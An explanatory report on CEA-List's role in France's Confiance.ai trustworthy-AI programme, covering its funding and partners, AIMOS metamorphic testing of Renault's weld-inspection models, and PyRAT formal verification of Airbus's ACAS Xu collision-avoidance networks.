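# CEA-List's role in the Confiance.ai trustworthy AI programme

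## The Confiance.ai programme, its funding and CEA-List's place in it

Confiance.ai was a French research programme that ran from January 2021 to September 2024. Nine large companies and four research organisations used it to develop methods and software for building machine learning into critical systems, whose failure can injure people or cause serious economic or environmental damage. IRT SystemX, a French technological research institute, led the programme. Most of its €45 million budget was public money.

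CEA, France's public body for research on atomic and alternative energy, was one of the four research organisations. It took part through CEA-List, its institute for digital systems, which contributed researchers and several tools for examining neural networks. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple numerical units. A computer adjusts the units' settings until the model gives the right answers on a large set of examples, and no person writes the rule it follows.

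### Why a learned model lacks the usual evidence of safety

Aviation, rail and nuclear power have an established way of showing that software is safe. Engineers write down what the software must do, refine those requirements into a design and then into code, and record which requirement each piece of code comes from. An inspector can trace these links in either direction. In *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), François Terrier, who directed CEA-List's research programmes at the time, points out that an engineer can justify any value in a conventional program by the requirement that produced it, but that this is generally impossible for a hyper-parameter of a neural network (a setting, such as the number of layers, that developers choose before training). No usable record connects the setting to a requirement, and the requirement itself was never precise.

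This imprecision arises because people use machine learning when they have many examples but no exact rule. No engineer can define a sound weld pixel by pixel, but a factory can photograph many welds and sort them. As Chiaroni (2021) puts it in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes*, the data serve to estimate a model, not to program one, so evaluating the model means judging a statistical fit. It is then hard to know whether the data represent the conditions of use, which measure of quality is right, and how anybody could run enough tests. According to Terrier, testing is difficult because the space of possible inputs is very large and engineers have no good definition of what counts as covering it.

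Neural networks also fail in ways that an average accuracy figure does not reveal. *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022) cites a network that mistook a panda for a gibbon after someone added a little noise to the picture, and one that failed to recognise a stop sign because of stickers. Such mistakes hardly matter in a system that recommends films, but they can be fatal in a vehicle. Chiaroni mentions that altered inputs had already caused Tesla's guidance to drive against the traffic.

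Terrier thinks a division between two professions lies behind the technical problem. AI developers and their users care most about whether people will accept a system, so they focus on explanations, transparency and fairness. Safety engineers care about whether they can certify it, so they focus on reliability, traceability and behaviour under disturbance. Terrier thinks that AI specialists have neglected safety and its standards, and that the engineers' concerns have to come first for critical systems. This view is to be expected from an institute that depends on industrial partnerships for its income and has long experience of software verification. But the companies had a similar complaint when the programme's staff interviewed them in 2021. They said they were adopting AI only timidly, mainly because they lacked a reliable design framework, according to the French trade publication ActuIA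 (2022).

### CEA-List before the programme

CEA-List works from Saclay, south of Paris, and from Grenoble. According to its activity report for 2021, most of its income comes from industrial partnerships, either directly or through national and European collaborative projects. It brought to this problem its experience of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing, by contrast, checks one input at a time. CEA-List's best-known formal verification tool is Frama-C, which analyses programs written in C.

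Formal verification once seemed as doubtful for ordinary software as it later did for neural networks. Terrier quotes three computer scientists, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who wrote in 1979 that program verification was "bound to fail". Certification procedures in aeronautics, rail and nuclear power now recommend formal verification. Terrier suggests that AI is where ordinary programs were in the 1980s.

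The parallel is encouraging, but a proof needs a property to prove, and Terrier is clear that AI systems differ greatly in whether they offer one:

- Symbolic AI consists of explicit rules and constraints, which have an exact mathematical meaning. The difficulty lies in their sheer number, often with no structure to organise them.
- Some learned systems come with a formal specification. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones on which CEA-List later worked with Airbus. Engineers can ask whether the network satisfies the specification, and the obstacle is the amount of computation that a proof demands.
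- Most learned systems, including image classifiers such as Renault's weld inspector, have no formal specification. Here engineers can still define a disturbance, for instance a range of brightness, and try to prove that the model's decision stays the same throughout it.

The last of these is a much weaker guarantee, because a classifier that misclassifies a weld at every level of brightness still passes the check.

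CEA began a strategy for trusted AI and its industrial use in 2018, and in 2019 it put Terrier in charge of building a research programme on the subject. The work included bringing the two professions together through workshops, theme days and the European research network Tailor. In the technical part of the work, CEA-List responded to the wish of Technip Energies, an energy engineering company, for assurance about a neural network by applying the principle of Frama-C to the language in which developers write most neural networks. According to CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed*, this led to PyRAT, a formal verification tool for such networks. Terrier reports that CEA-List used formal analysis on a Technip Energies application, the control of anchor line rupture on offshore drilling platforms, and proved the domain in which it operates safely and its robustness to realistic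 disturbances of the sensor data. CEA-List aimed to develop PyRAT further in Confiance.ai to make it faster and more accurate on high-definition images.

### The Grand Défi and its technological pillar

In July 2018 the Innovation Council, a French government body, selected two "Grands Défis" (grand challenges) on AI, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office. Grands Défis are public investment programmes for disruptive technology. One of the two concerned medical diagnosis. The other aimed to make systems that use AI secure, certifiable and reliable. Julien Chiaroni directed it from the General Secretariat for Investment, which manages such spending for the prime minister.

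PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* describes the three pillars of this Grand Défi. Confiance.ai was the technological pillar and dealt with the design of reliable systems. PRISSMA, a project on the safety of autonomous vehicles, was the pillar for evaluating applications. The third pillar was standardisation, for which Afnor, the French standards association, coordinated an effort to bring companies into the European and international committees that write AI standards. Braunschweig and colleagues write that Confiance.ai aimed to supply methods and tools with which a company could certify a system, not to certify any system itself. The division of labour between the pillars explains this limit.

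Thirteen core partners ran the programme. The companies were Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The research organisations were CEA, Inria (the national institute for computer science), IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. IRT SystemX assembled and managed the programme, according to the launch release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021). The partners' staff worked at two shared sites, Saclay and Toulouse. Laboratories, start-ups and other firms joined later, bringing the total to about fifty.

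The programme had seven research and development projects, all listed in the agenda of its 2022 conference, CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Days* (2022). Four roughly followed the life of a machine-learning component: engineering the data, designing a trustworthy model, characterising and qualifying it, and embedding it in its target hardware. Two more cut across those stages, one writing processes and guidelines and the other working on a strategy for verification and certification. The seventh integrated the tools and ran the use cases.

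The programme defined "use case" strictly. Braunschweig and colleagues list four conditions: the partner had to bring a function it had built with AI, an objection some authority had raised against accepting it, access to the data or knowledge behind it, and the person responsible for the product, who would judge the tools. The second condition was unusual because it tied each tool to an actual refusal or doubt, so a good score on a public benchmark would not be enough. Companies found the third condition hard to meet, since data and network designs are often trade secrets. The programme therefore allowed partners to try the tools privately on cases they could not share, which protected the secrets but also kept the results private.

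The October release *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021) names six initial use cases, and Braunschweig and colleagues give the owners of five. The sixth very probably came from Air Liquide, because in March 2022 one of its researchers presented work on forecasting customer demand.

| Initial use case | Partner that supplied it | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding road scenes from a camera | Valeo | Images |
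| Visual inspection of welds | Renault | Images |
| Predicting demand for liquid air | Air Liquide (probable) | Time series |
| Interpreting aerial photographs | Airbus | Images |
| Visual industrial control | Safran | Images |
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | Airbus | Networks that replace a look-up table |

A year later, ActuIA reported eleven initial use cases, so the partners had either added some by the end of 2021 or begun to count differently. Braunschweig and colleagues describe the first year's applications as low in criticality, for example with a person in the loop.

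The partners spent nine months on a common roadmap before work began in January 2021. The official launch followed on 1 July, and on 6 October they presented their first results in Toulouse, including about twenty software or methodological components they had assessed on the six use cases. The first year went into surveying the state of the art and existing tools, according to the closing white paper, Morvan (2024), *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*. A first version of the shared software environment was ready at the end of 2021, and the companies could install it on their own machines from spring 2022. The partners opened their methods and catalogue to outsiders on 7 March 2024. The programme ended that September, as IRT Saint Exupéry confirms, three months short of the four years its announcements usually mention.

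### The money

Confiance.ai had a budget of €45 million for 2021 to 2024. At the launch, Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, the minister delegate for transport, said that €30 million of it came from the Programme d'investissements d'avenir, a state investment programme. The partners presumably covered the other €15 million, in cash or in the salaries of the people they assigned, but the launch release does not explain the difference. The programme's 2021 and 2024 announcements do not divide the budget among the partners, so CEA's share is unknown. As a public research body, CEA could have received state money through the programme, paid for its own staff, or done both.

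Sources also differ on which public fund the money came from. The Cour des comptes traces the Grand Défi to the Fonds pour l'innovation et l'industrie, a state innovation fund, while CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024) credits France 2030. The president announced France 2030 in October 2021, nine months after the programme began, and the plan then absorbed part of the earlier investment programme, so the two names may refer to the same money. There may be no clear account of the funding. The Cour des comptes found that momentum behind both AI Grands Défis faded when their coordinators left, and that the state's tracking of funding and results was patchy afterwards.

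The staffing figure in the 2021 announcements, more than 300 full-time equivalents, is also ambiguous. If 300 people had worked full time for four years, the €45 million budget would have come to €37,500 per person per year, which is too little to employ an engineer in France. If the figure means 300 person-years over the whole programme, the budget comes to €150,000 per person-year, a plausible full cost. So either the announcements counted person-years, or the partners paid large salary costs outside the €45 million. CEA's share of the staff is unclear, as is its share of the money.

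### What CEA-List did in the programme

CEA-List was a research partner that supplied people and tools, while people from other organisations held the top posts. Yannick Bonhomme directed the programme and Bertrand Braunschweig was its scientific coordinator, both from IRT SystemX. Emmanuelle Escorihuela chaired the steering committee at the launch, Rodolphe Gelin of Renault chaired it in 2022, and Juliette Mattioli of Thales chaired it in 2024. Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide chaired the executive committee in 2024. CEA-List's page on PyRAT mistakenly calls the programme "its in-house Confiance.ai trusted AI project". CEA-List's *Validating theoretical concepts on real-world use cases* more accurately calls it a "French national initiative".

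At the October 2022 conference, two people presented the results of each of the seven projects. Two of the speakers were from CEA-List: Morayo Adedjouma, who co-presented the certification strategy project, and Angélique Loesch, who co-presented the data engineering project. Each also chaired a workshop on the same subject. The agenda lists neither as a project leader, though the choice of speakers suggests that they had a leading part. The other five projects had no speaker from CEA-List.

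A workshop session on the programme in March 2022 supports this. The schedule, SafeAI's *Confiance.ai* (2022), lists CEA researchers on four of the seven talks, which covered the programme's general approach, structured arguments for trusting a system, the quality of training data and cheaper ways of labelling images. Terrier chaired the session with Braunschweig and Gelin. The schedule gives Braunschweig's and Gelin's posts in Confiance.ai but lists Terrier as director of CEA's AI programme, which suggests that he spoke for a partner and held no post in Confiance.ai itself.

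CEA-List brought some of its own work from outside the programme to Confiance.ai. PyRAT grew out of Frama-C and the work for Technip Energies, and CEA-List developed it further through Confiance.ai and its partnership with that company. Pixano, a CEA tool for checking the quality and completeness of training data, appears to have a similar history, since Braunschweig and colleagues cite a 2020 publication for it. CAISAR is an open-source platform that passes a stated property to suitable verification tools. Its first paper dates from 2022, during the programme, but Terrier presented it in 2023 as a platform that CEA was developing within its own strategy. CEA-List also brought AIMOS, which tests a model by changing its inputs in known ways and had an industrial trial on Renault's weld inspection.

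## Testing Renault's weld inspection models with AIMOS

Renault's use case came from a plant where robots weld rear axle parts together. Several cameras photograph each weld from different angles. An operator studies the pictures on a screen and classifies the weld as compliant, non-compliant or unknown. Unknown welds get a closer technical examination. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) point out in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* that nearly all the welds are good, which is likely to dull the operator's attention. Renault therefore set out to build a model that would assist the operator by judging each weld first.

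Renault trained the model on past photographs of compliant and non-compliant welds. Braunschweig and colleagues explain that it chose a neural network because people who are not software experts can train one. The model classified welds very well, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it. According to CEA-List's announcement of March 2024, although Renault had shown that the idea was feasible, the managers were reluctant to use the model at stations where an operator monitored quality, above all for critical welds. Their caution made sense because a vehicle's safety depends on these welds, and managers cannot tell from a high score on clear photographs how the model will perform when a camera slips out of focus or a lamp dims.

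Sources describe the welded part differently. CEA-List's article on AIMOS refers to rear-axle welds, the 2024 announcement to vehicle-frame welds, and Braunschweig and colleagues to chassis welds. These are almost certainly the same use case. Renault supplied only one of the programme's initial use cases. Kaakai and Raffi, who call it the "Renault Welding Use Case", place it in a plant that makes parts for the "ground connection" of vehicles, a literal translation of the French term for axles and suspension, which belong to the chassis. They also thank Dominique Tachet of Renault, who co-wrote a paper on AIMOS with three CEA-List researchers.

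### How metamorphic testing works

An ordinary test needs an oracle, a way of knowing the right answer. For a weld photograph, the oracle is a person who examines the weld and labels the picture. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, by ur Rehman and Izurieta, recommends metamorphic testing for complex systems that lack an oracle. The method relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a model's answers to related inputs should compare. Colonval and Bouquet explain in *New convex-based metamorphic relations and large-scale machine learning model evaluation* that such a relation does not check for one specific output.

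For a weld classifier the procedure has four steps:

1. The tester chooses a transformation *t*, for instance a blur of a certain strength.
2. The tester states the relation that should hold. A slightly blurred photograph still shows the same weld, so the model *f* should give the same answer to both versions: *f(t(x)) = f(x)* for every photograph *x*.
3. Software applies *t* to each of *N* photographs and runs the model on the original and on the altered copy.
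4. Software counts the pairs of answers that break the relation. This count divided by *N* is the violation rate, and the remaining share of pairs measures the model's stability under that blur.

The tester can repeat the procedure with stronger blurs to see where the model's answer begins to change. The relation can also require the answer to change in a particular way. In CEA-List's trial on Airbus's drone networks, for example, it required a mirrored approach to produce a mirrored manoeuvre.

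None of these steps requires knowing whether the weld is sound. If a model calls a weld compliant in the sharp photograph and non-compliant in the blurred copy, one of the answers must be wrong, and the tester can record a failure without finding out which. A factory can therefore make many tests from any photograph taken on the line, labelled or not, which is useful when defects are rare. Renault later released 22,851 weld images for a public competition, and only 500 of them show a defect, according to the competition's description, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*.

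The reasoning fails if the transformation destroys the evidence. If a blur is heavy enough to hide a crack, a model that switches from "non-compliant" to "unknown" has behaved correctly, but the test would count a violation. The tester therefore has to limit the strength of each disturbance before counting violations.

### What AIMOS did with the weld images

AIMOS (AI Metamorphism Observing Software) automates this procedure. CEA-List developed it under Confiance.ai, at the same time as CAISAR. According to *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022), AIMOS takes as input a dataset, a property that the model should satisfy and a transformation. It derives the property that should hold after the transformation and tests the model against it. The software includes common transformations, such as rotation and added noise, and users can add others.

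Chihani writes in *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods* that AIMOS works with any type of model, whether it handles images, tables or time series. The method compares a model's answers and does not depend on how the model reaches them, which is a practical advantage for companies that treat their network designs as trade secrets.

CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, dated 19 April 2023, describes the Renault trial. According to the article, an automated process generated weld images of varying quality, with disturbances that included changes in focus and exposure. AIMOS then measured how far several models remained accurate under disturbances within preset limits, and CEA-List ranked the models by stability. A chart in the article plots stability on increasingly blurry images, but the text does not give the number of models, the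 limits or any scores. The article shows that AIMOS could distinguish between the models, but not how much they differed or whether the best was stable enough for a critical weld.

The ranking depends heavily on the limits. Before the AIMOS article appeared, the programme's researchers had already tested a weld classifier with changes in lighting, two kinds of blur, and dead pixels and columns like those of a failing sensor. Braunschweig and colleagues concluded that only the owner of the use case could decide which disturbances were relevant and how strong they would realistically be. Kaakai and Raffi made these decisions with Renault's staff for the model they studied, choosing brightness and blur because they affected it most. They then ran the model on artificially altered images and found the range in which it performed well. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms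 that are right with the share of defects it finds, dropped sharply outside its brightness range.

This is a sensible way to find out where one model can work, but limits based on one model's strengths would favour that model in a comparison. A fair ranking needs limits based on conditions on the production line.

### Choosing between an accurate model and a stable one

An invented example shows how a factory could use a stability ranking. Model A is right on 97% of clean images but changes its answer on 20% of blurred ones. Model B is right on 95% of clean images and changes its answer on 4% of blurred ones. In the worst case, every changed answer was right before the blur and wrong after it, so model A is right on 77% of blurred images and model B on 91%.

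If a share *b* of all images is blurred, model A's overall accuracy is 97 − 20*b* per cent and model B's is 95 − 4*b* per cent. The two are equal when 16*b* = 2, so *b* = 12.5%.

| Share of images with blur | Model A right (invented) | Model B right (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 12.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 30% | 91.0% | 93.8% |

Model A is the better choice for a factory with steady cameras, and model B is better where more than an eighth of the images are blurred. AIMOS provides the 20% and 4% figures, but someone has to measure *b* on the production line.

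A factory could also keep blurred images from reaching the model. Kaakai and Raffi, from Thales and IRT SystemX, built a monitor that raises an alarm when an image is too dark, too bright or too blurred. If the factory sends those images to the operator, model A becomes attractive again, but the operator has more work. LNE, a French testing and certification body, evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images. Depending on the disturbance, the monitor caught between 90% and 100% of the seriously disturbed images, but between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. On a line where disturbed images are rarer than in LNE's set, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

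### What a stable model can still get wrong

AIMOS tests a model only on the images generated for the test, so CEA-List's article goes too far in describing it as software that "ensures that AI models are robust to disturbances". If a model keeps its answer on all of 1,000 altered images, the result is still statistically consistent with a violation rate of about 0.3% on other images of the same kind, and it has no bearing on different kinds. Loss of focus blurs a picture differently from the vibration of a production line, and a model that copes with blur and darkness separately may fail on a picture that is both blurred and dark. Ruling out every failure within the limits would require a proof, which PyRAT and the other tools that CAISAR brings together are meant to provide.

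A more basic problem is that a stable model can still be wrong. A model that answered "compliant" to every image would come first in a ranking by stability alone, because no blur would ever change its answer. On the 22,851 images that Renault released, it would be right 97.8% of the time, slightly more often than model A in the example, but it would miss all 500 defects. A factory therefore also needs labelled defects, however scarce, to find out whether a stable model detects anything.

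Quality managers may also want to know why a model accepts or rejects a weld. Braunschweig and colleagues tried several explanation methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a decision, and found that the classifier gave particular weight to one part of the weld. They suggested that such pictures could help persuade a quality manager. Highlighting can reveal that a model relies on the background, but it does not establish that the verdict is right.

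### What happened after the trial

In the April 2023 article, CEA-List reported that Renault was planning to integrate AIMOS into its quality control process. Later that year, Chihani rated the software's maturity as high, with a graphical interface still to come. It is unclear whether Renault carried out the plan. According to the March 2024 announcement, the programme's partners used components to evaluate robustness, explanations and monitoring on the weld case, as part of the first full trial of the programme's end-to-end methodology, but the announcement does not name AIMOS. The closest thing to a follow-up is a talk by Rodolphe Gelin of Renault at an industry event in September 2024. According to a summary by the consultancy Artefact (2024), he said Renault's central AI team used tools "like those from Confiance.ai" to validate the robustness and accuracy of its systems. These tools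 may have included AIMOS.

The model had not replaced the operator by early 2025. IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025) announced a public competition on 20 February 2025, with Renault's support. *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, which its countdown dates to about the same day, reports that a human operator still consistently performed the inspection because of the legal dimension of user safety. This does not show that Renault had dropped AIMOS, since engineers can use it to choose between models long before any reaches the line. But technical evidence could answer only part of the objection, because a better stability score would not change the legal position. The competition's goal was therefore a model that would reduce the number of images the operator had to check.

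The competition ran from March to August 2025 and scored models on more than stability. A model could answer "OK", "KO" (defective) or "unknown", and had to answer "unknown" when an image fell outside the stated conditions. The organisers' *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* gives robustness 25% of the total score, second only to basic performance at 30%. The organisers' software changed the blur and light in images, as AIMOS did, and also rotated and shifted them. It then compared the models' answers with the true labels, so a model that always answered "OK" scored very low.

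The protocol also assigned penalty points to the model's decisions. Passing a defective weld incurred 3,000 points. Rejecting a weld incurred 30 points if it was sound and 26.4 if it was defective, while sending it to the operator incurred 20 points if it was sound and 41 if it was defective. Under these penalties, a model should pass a weld only if the probability that it is sound is at least 99.3%, reject it if that probability is below about 59%, and send it to the operator in between. The direction of a changed answer therefore matters far more than the number of changes. If blur makes model A reject sound welds, the factory loses some time, but if blur makes it pass defective ones, even a 4% violation rate could be unacceptable.

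Realistic limits on rotation and shift remained hard to set. The competition's description allowed for rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 100 pixels, while the scoring protocol tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 20 pixels.

More than a thousand submissions raised the overall score from 30 to 85 out of 100, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). On the organisers' scale, a model that misclassified 2.5% to 5% of welds and had a 5% error rate in spotting unsuitable images would have scored about 90.

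## Checking Airbus's collision avoidance networks with AIMOS, PyRAT and CAISAR

Unlike Renault's weld use case, Airbus's has a written specification. The original ACAS Xu system looks up the right manoeuvre for each encounter in a large table. The version researchers use as a standard test replaces the table with 45 small neural networks. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance between the drone and the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

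### The mirror test

CEA-List first used AIMOS to test whether these networks respond symmetrically. If the advisory is a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left, it should be a strong left turn for the mirror-image approach from the right. "Clear of conflict" should stay the same. CEA-List reports that 42 of the 45 networks gave the expected advisory for more than 95% of mirrored approaches, while the other three did so for only 60% to 70%.

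Girard-Satabin and colleagues had already published symmetry test results for the same networks in 2022, and their figures look rather different. They sorted the results by "previous answer", which probably means the advisory before mirroring.

| Advisory before mirroring | Matching answers, average over the 45 networks |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 89.7% |
| Weak left | 95.9% |
| Weak right | 99.6% |
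| Strong left | 95.3% |
| Strong right | 99.8% |

The table's figures are compatible with those in CEA-List's later article. The article counts networks, whereas the table averages across them, so three poor networks have little effect on the mean. If 42 networks score between 95% and 100% and three between 60% and 70%, the overall average must lie between 92.7% and 98%. The unweighted mean of the table's five rows is 96.1%, which falls within that range.

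The count of networks is more useful to an engineer deciding which ones to retrain, but the table shows where the mismatches occur. The networks matched less often after a left turn than after a right turn, and least often after "clear of conflict". The last figure is the most worrying, because a mismatch there means the drone would fly straight in one encounter and turn in the mirror-image encounter. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as when two advisories have nearly equal scores, but a symmetry test does not distinguish these from dangerous ones.

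### What PyRAT proves

PyRAT, which CEA-List has developed since 2019, checks a whole region of inputs at once. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) defines the task using a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, both specified by the user. The property holds exactly when *N(X) ⊆ Y*, where *N(X)* is the set of all outputs that the network *N* can produce from *X*.

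Researchers have written ten such properties for ACAS Xu. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone:

- Inputs: distance ρ ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder's speed ≤ 60.
- Required output: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

The units are feet and feet per second, so the intruder is at least 17 km away. The drone follows the advisory with the lowest score, so the limit is meant to stop "clear of conflict" from scoring badly when there is no danger. It does not guarantee that the drone flies straight on. If "clear of conflict" scores 1,400 and "weak left" scores 1,300, the property holds and the drone still turns. Proving property 1 therefore establishes less than its plain-language purpose, whichever verification tool is used.

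Airbus can require more, because it has the original look-up table (*LUT*). Lemesle and colleagues give the full requirement as *N(x) ⊆ LUT(x)* for every input *x*, which means the network may only choose a manoeuvre that the table allows.

The obstacle is computing *N(X)*. Most neurons in these networks apply a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each of these neurons can therefore behave in two ways, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each one added. Computing *N(X)* exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as the network grows.

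PyRAT avoids the exact computation through abstract interpretation, a technique from ordinary software verification. It encloses the inputs in a simple shape and pushes the shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it wherever necessary so that no possible output falls outside. There are then three cases:

- If the final shape lies inside *Y*, so does *N(X)*, and the answer is "true".
- If the final shape lies wholly outside *Y*, or a separate search finds an input that breaks the property, the answer is "false", with a counterexample.
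- If the shape lies partly outside *Y* and the search finds nothing, the answer is "unknown". PyRAT reports a timeout separately.

The approximation errs in one direction only. It can leave a true property unproved, but it cannot make a false one look proved.

### Intervals, zonotopes and splitting

How often the answer is "unknown" depends on the shape. For example, suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, two neurons *a* = ReLU(*x* + 2) and *b* = ReLU(*x* + 1), and the output *a* − *b*. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 2.

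The simplest shape is an interval for each quantity. Here *a* lies in [1, 3] and *b* in [0, 2]. Their difference is at most 3 − 0 and at least 1 − 2, so the output lies in [−1, 3]. Since 3 is more than 2, the answer is "unknown". But *a* = 3 requires *x* = 1 and *b* = 0 requires *x* = −1, so the two cannot occur together. The calculation includes this impossible case because intervals do not record that *a* and *b* depend on the same input.

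A zonotope does record it, by expressing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. With *x* = ε, neither neuron receives a negative number, so *a* = 2 + ε and *b* = 1 + ε. The output is (2 + ε) − (1 + ε), which is exactly 1, so the property is true.

Zonotopes lose precision when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative. Suppose that *b* is ReLU(*x*) instead. ReLU now has a bend in the middle of the range, and a zonotope can only represent straight relations. PyRAT therefore replaces the bend with a sloping band that contains it, which requires a new symbol ε′:

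*b* = ε/2 + 1/4 + ε′/4

The output becomes 7/4 + ε/2 − ε′/4, which ranges from 1 to 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the property holds, but the answer is again "unknown".

Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem into parts. When *x* lies between −1 and 0, *b* is zero and the output is *x* + 2, which is at most 2. When *x* lies between 0 and 1, *b* equals *x* and the output is 2. Both parts satisfy the property, so the whole range does. On a real network, PyRAT estimates which input has the most influence on the property, splits that input's range and analyses the parts. It repeats this until it has settled every part or run out of time. It can also split on a neuron, treating the neuron's input as positive in one branch and negative in the other. For ReLU networks, this method would always reach "true" or "false" if it had unlimited time.

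### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

The standard test covers properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the remaining six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Lemesle and colleagues ran them on a single processor thread with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The constrained zonotopes in their results are zonotopes with extra inequalities that make them fit more tightly around each bend.

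| Method | Proved | False | Undecided | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 4 | 13 | 169 | 27 |
| Constrained zonotopes | 42 | 13 | 131 | 137 |
| Zonotopes, splitting inputs | 133 | 45 | 8 | 3,377 |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting inputs | 138 | 47 | 1 | 2,921 |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting neurons | 83 | 42 | 61 | 11,022 |

PyRAT settled all but one check in about 49 minutes, mainly by splitting the input space, which has only five dimensions. It found 47 properties to be false, so the network breaks its specification in a quarter of the checks. PyRAT can give the engineer a concrete encounter in which this happens, whereas AIMOS reports percentages that provide no such verdict.

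Lemesle and colleagues also describe a collaboration in which Airbus used this kind of result in practice. The networks had to run on embedded hardware, so they used 8-bit whole numbers in place of most decimals, and CEA-List had to add a way to bound the resulting rounding errors. Airbus then built a hybrid system that uses a network only where PyRAT has verified it, presumably keeping the table for the rest, and presented a route to certification under the aeronautical standard ED-324/ARP6983. This is a sensible way to handle "unknown" answers, because a region without a proof takes up some memory for the table but does not make the drone less safe.

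### Why images allow only a local proof

Renault has no table to fall back on, so there is no set *X* of "all sound welds" to put into the property. What engineers can do is start from one particular picture *x*₀ and prove local robustness around it. The property is that for every picture *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ ε,

argmaxᵢ *N*(*x*′)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ *N*(*x*₀)ᵢ

Here ε is a fixed number, no longer a symbol in a zonotope. The condition on *x*′ means no pixel changes by more than ε, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. So the formula requires the network to put every slightly altered picture in the same class as the original.

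Such a proof holds only around *x*₀, so the next weld on the line needs its own proof. A small ε also leaves out much of what goes wrong in a factory. If a lamp dims by a fifth, bright pixels change far more than a small ε allows, and the engineer needs a different formula for brightness. *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition*, from CEA-List, gives the recognition of road signs in rain or low light as an example of what PyRAT can verify. Low light is fairly easy to express as a formula, but rain is much harder, and a proof based on a crude formula for rain might guarantee little about how the network behaves in real rain.

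Size is the other difficulty. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so splitting the range of one input at a time achieves almost nothing and PyRAT has to split on neurons instead. Lemesle and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 2.5 million parameters, allowing 100 seconds for each of 100 pictures. PyRAT proved robustness for 32 pictures, found counterexamples for 12 and left 56 undecided. Industrial partners in projects such as Confiance.ai considered even pictures of 224 × 224 pixels small, although these have 49 times as many pixels.

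CEA-List adapted PyRAT to such pictures by running it on graphics processors and reducing its memory use, but changing the networks seems to have helped most. Some training methods use abstract interpretation to produce networks that are easier to verify. On networks trained this way, with 224 × 224 pictures and 95% accuracy, PyRAT proved robustness to small disturbances for more than 90% of the test set. A company that wants proofs should therefore plan for them before training, because a finished network may be too hard to verify.

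Moving to graphics processors also weakens the guarantee slightly. Computers round decimal numbers, and PyRAT can use the most pessimistic rounding at every step only on an ordinary processor. On a graphics processor, a rounding error could in principle hide a violation very close to the limit.

CEA-List includes Renault's weld inspection among PyRAT's applications, and CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* lists it for CAISAR too. Neither gives results, so it is unclear how many weld images the tools could prove robust, or for what ε.

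### PyRAT against other verification tools

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, provides better outside evidence of how PyRAT compares with other verification tools. It runs the tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The heavy penalty suits a field where a false proof is worse than no proof.

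PyRAT came third in its first competition, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. It came second in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and third again in 2025. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, from a team now based at the University of Illinois, won all four competitions.

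| Year | PyRAT's place | Tools ranked | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3rd | 7 | Marabou |
| 2024 | 2nd | 8 | PyRAT |
| 2025 | 3rd | 7 | NeuralSAT |
| 2026 | 3rd | 13 | Vibecheck |

In 2025 PyRAT scored 1,228 points, against 1,567 for α,β-CROWN and 1,430 for NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues counted no wrong answers from PyRAT under the strict rule for accepting counterexamples, and two under a more tolerant rule. Lemesle and colleagues found that in 2024 it had about 500 more timeouts than α,β-CROWN, about 400 of them on true properties, and that it fell behind on larger input spaces such as image classification. It did particularly well on problems with few inputs. Airbus's networks have few inputs, unlike ordinary image classifiers.

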